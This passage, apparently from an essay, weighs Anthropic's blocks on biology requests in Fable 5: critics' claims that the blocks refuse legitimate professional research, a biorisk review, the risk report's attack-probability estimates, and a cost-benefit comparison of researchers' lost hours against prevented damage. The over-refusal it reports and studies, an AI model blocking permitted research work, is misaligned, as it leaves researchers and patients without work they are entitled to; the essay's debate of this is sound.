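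Its sponsor was Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, and it relies on two of Mechanize's own essays. These ties don't make the reasoning wrong. The August update has answered the complaint about coursework and health questions. The complaint about professional research still stands, and *BioSecBench-Refusal*, by Patrick Boyle and others, makes it too.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes a more academic version of the sceptical case. It reviewed the research available at the time, found much of it speculative or weak in its methods, and concluded that the models of that period posed no immediate risk. Anthropic agrees about its own 2025 models, which it says were well below the point of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user. It disagrees with the sceptics about models released since then, which the review could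 not assess.

Critics also point out that determined users can go elsewhere, as the reseller platform did when it switched to a competitor. The biologist thinks American restrictions would delay access to the most advanced abilities by less than a year because of Chinese models. A block on Fable 5 therefore protects people only from whatever Fable 5 can do that the best available alternative can't. A delay of several months could still help if defenders use the time, for instance to improve DNA screening.

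Anthropic essentially replies that the possible losses are too lopsided to wait for certainty. Its risk report, as thezvi describes it, says that even a 1 per cent annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Anthropic thinks a new biological weapon could do at least ten times as much harm as COVID-19, but that a pathogen alone is unlikely to cause human extinction.

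The report also estimates the chance of such an attack. For each well-resourced group, it puts the chance of an attempt at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying the three highest figures gives 1 in 500 per decade for each group. The report's overall estimate ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, and the high end would fit about ten such groups. thezvi thinks even the high end is too low, because large states would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed.

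Whether the blocks are worthwhile depends heavily on where the true figure falls in that range. Suppose that the damage is ten times that of COVID-19, that a 1 per cent annual chance of COVID-19 costs $200 billion, and that the blocks prevent one-twentieth of the risk. They would then save about $20 billion a year at the high estimate and about $50 million at the low estimate. If 100,000 researchers each lost ten hours a year to the blocks, at $60 an hour, the blocks would cost $60 million a year. That is far less than they would save at the high estimate, but slightly more than they would save at the low one.

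Those hours don't include any delay the blocks cause in treatments reaching patients, which could easily be the largest harm. Nobody seems to have measured it. Anthropic could start by admitting eligible laboratories to the verification programme in random order and comparing the research of those already admitted with that of those still waiting.
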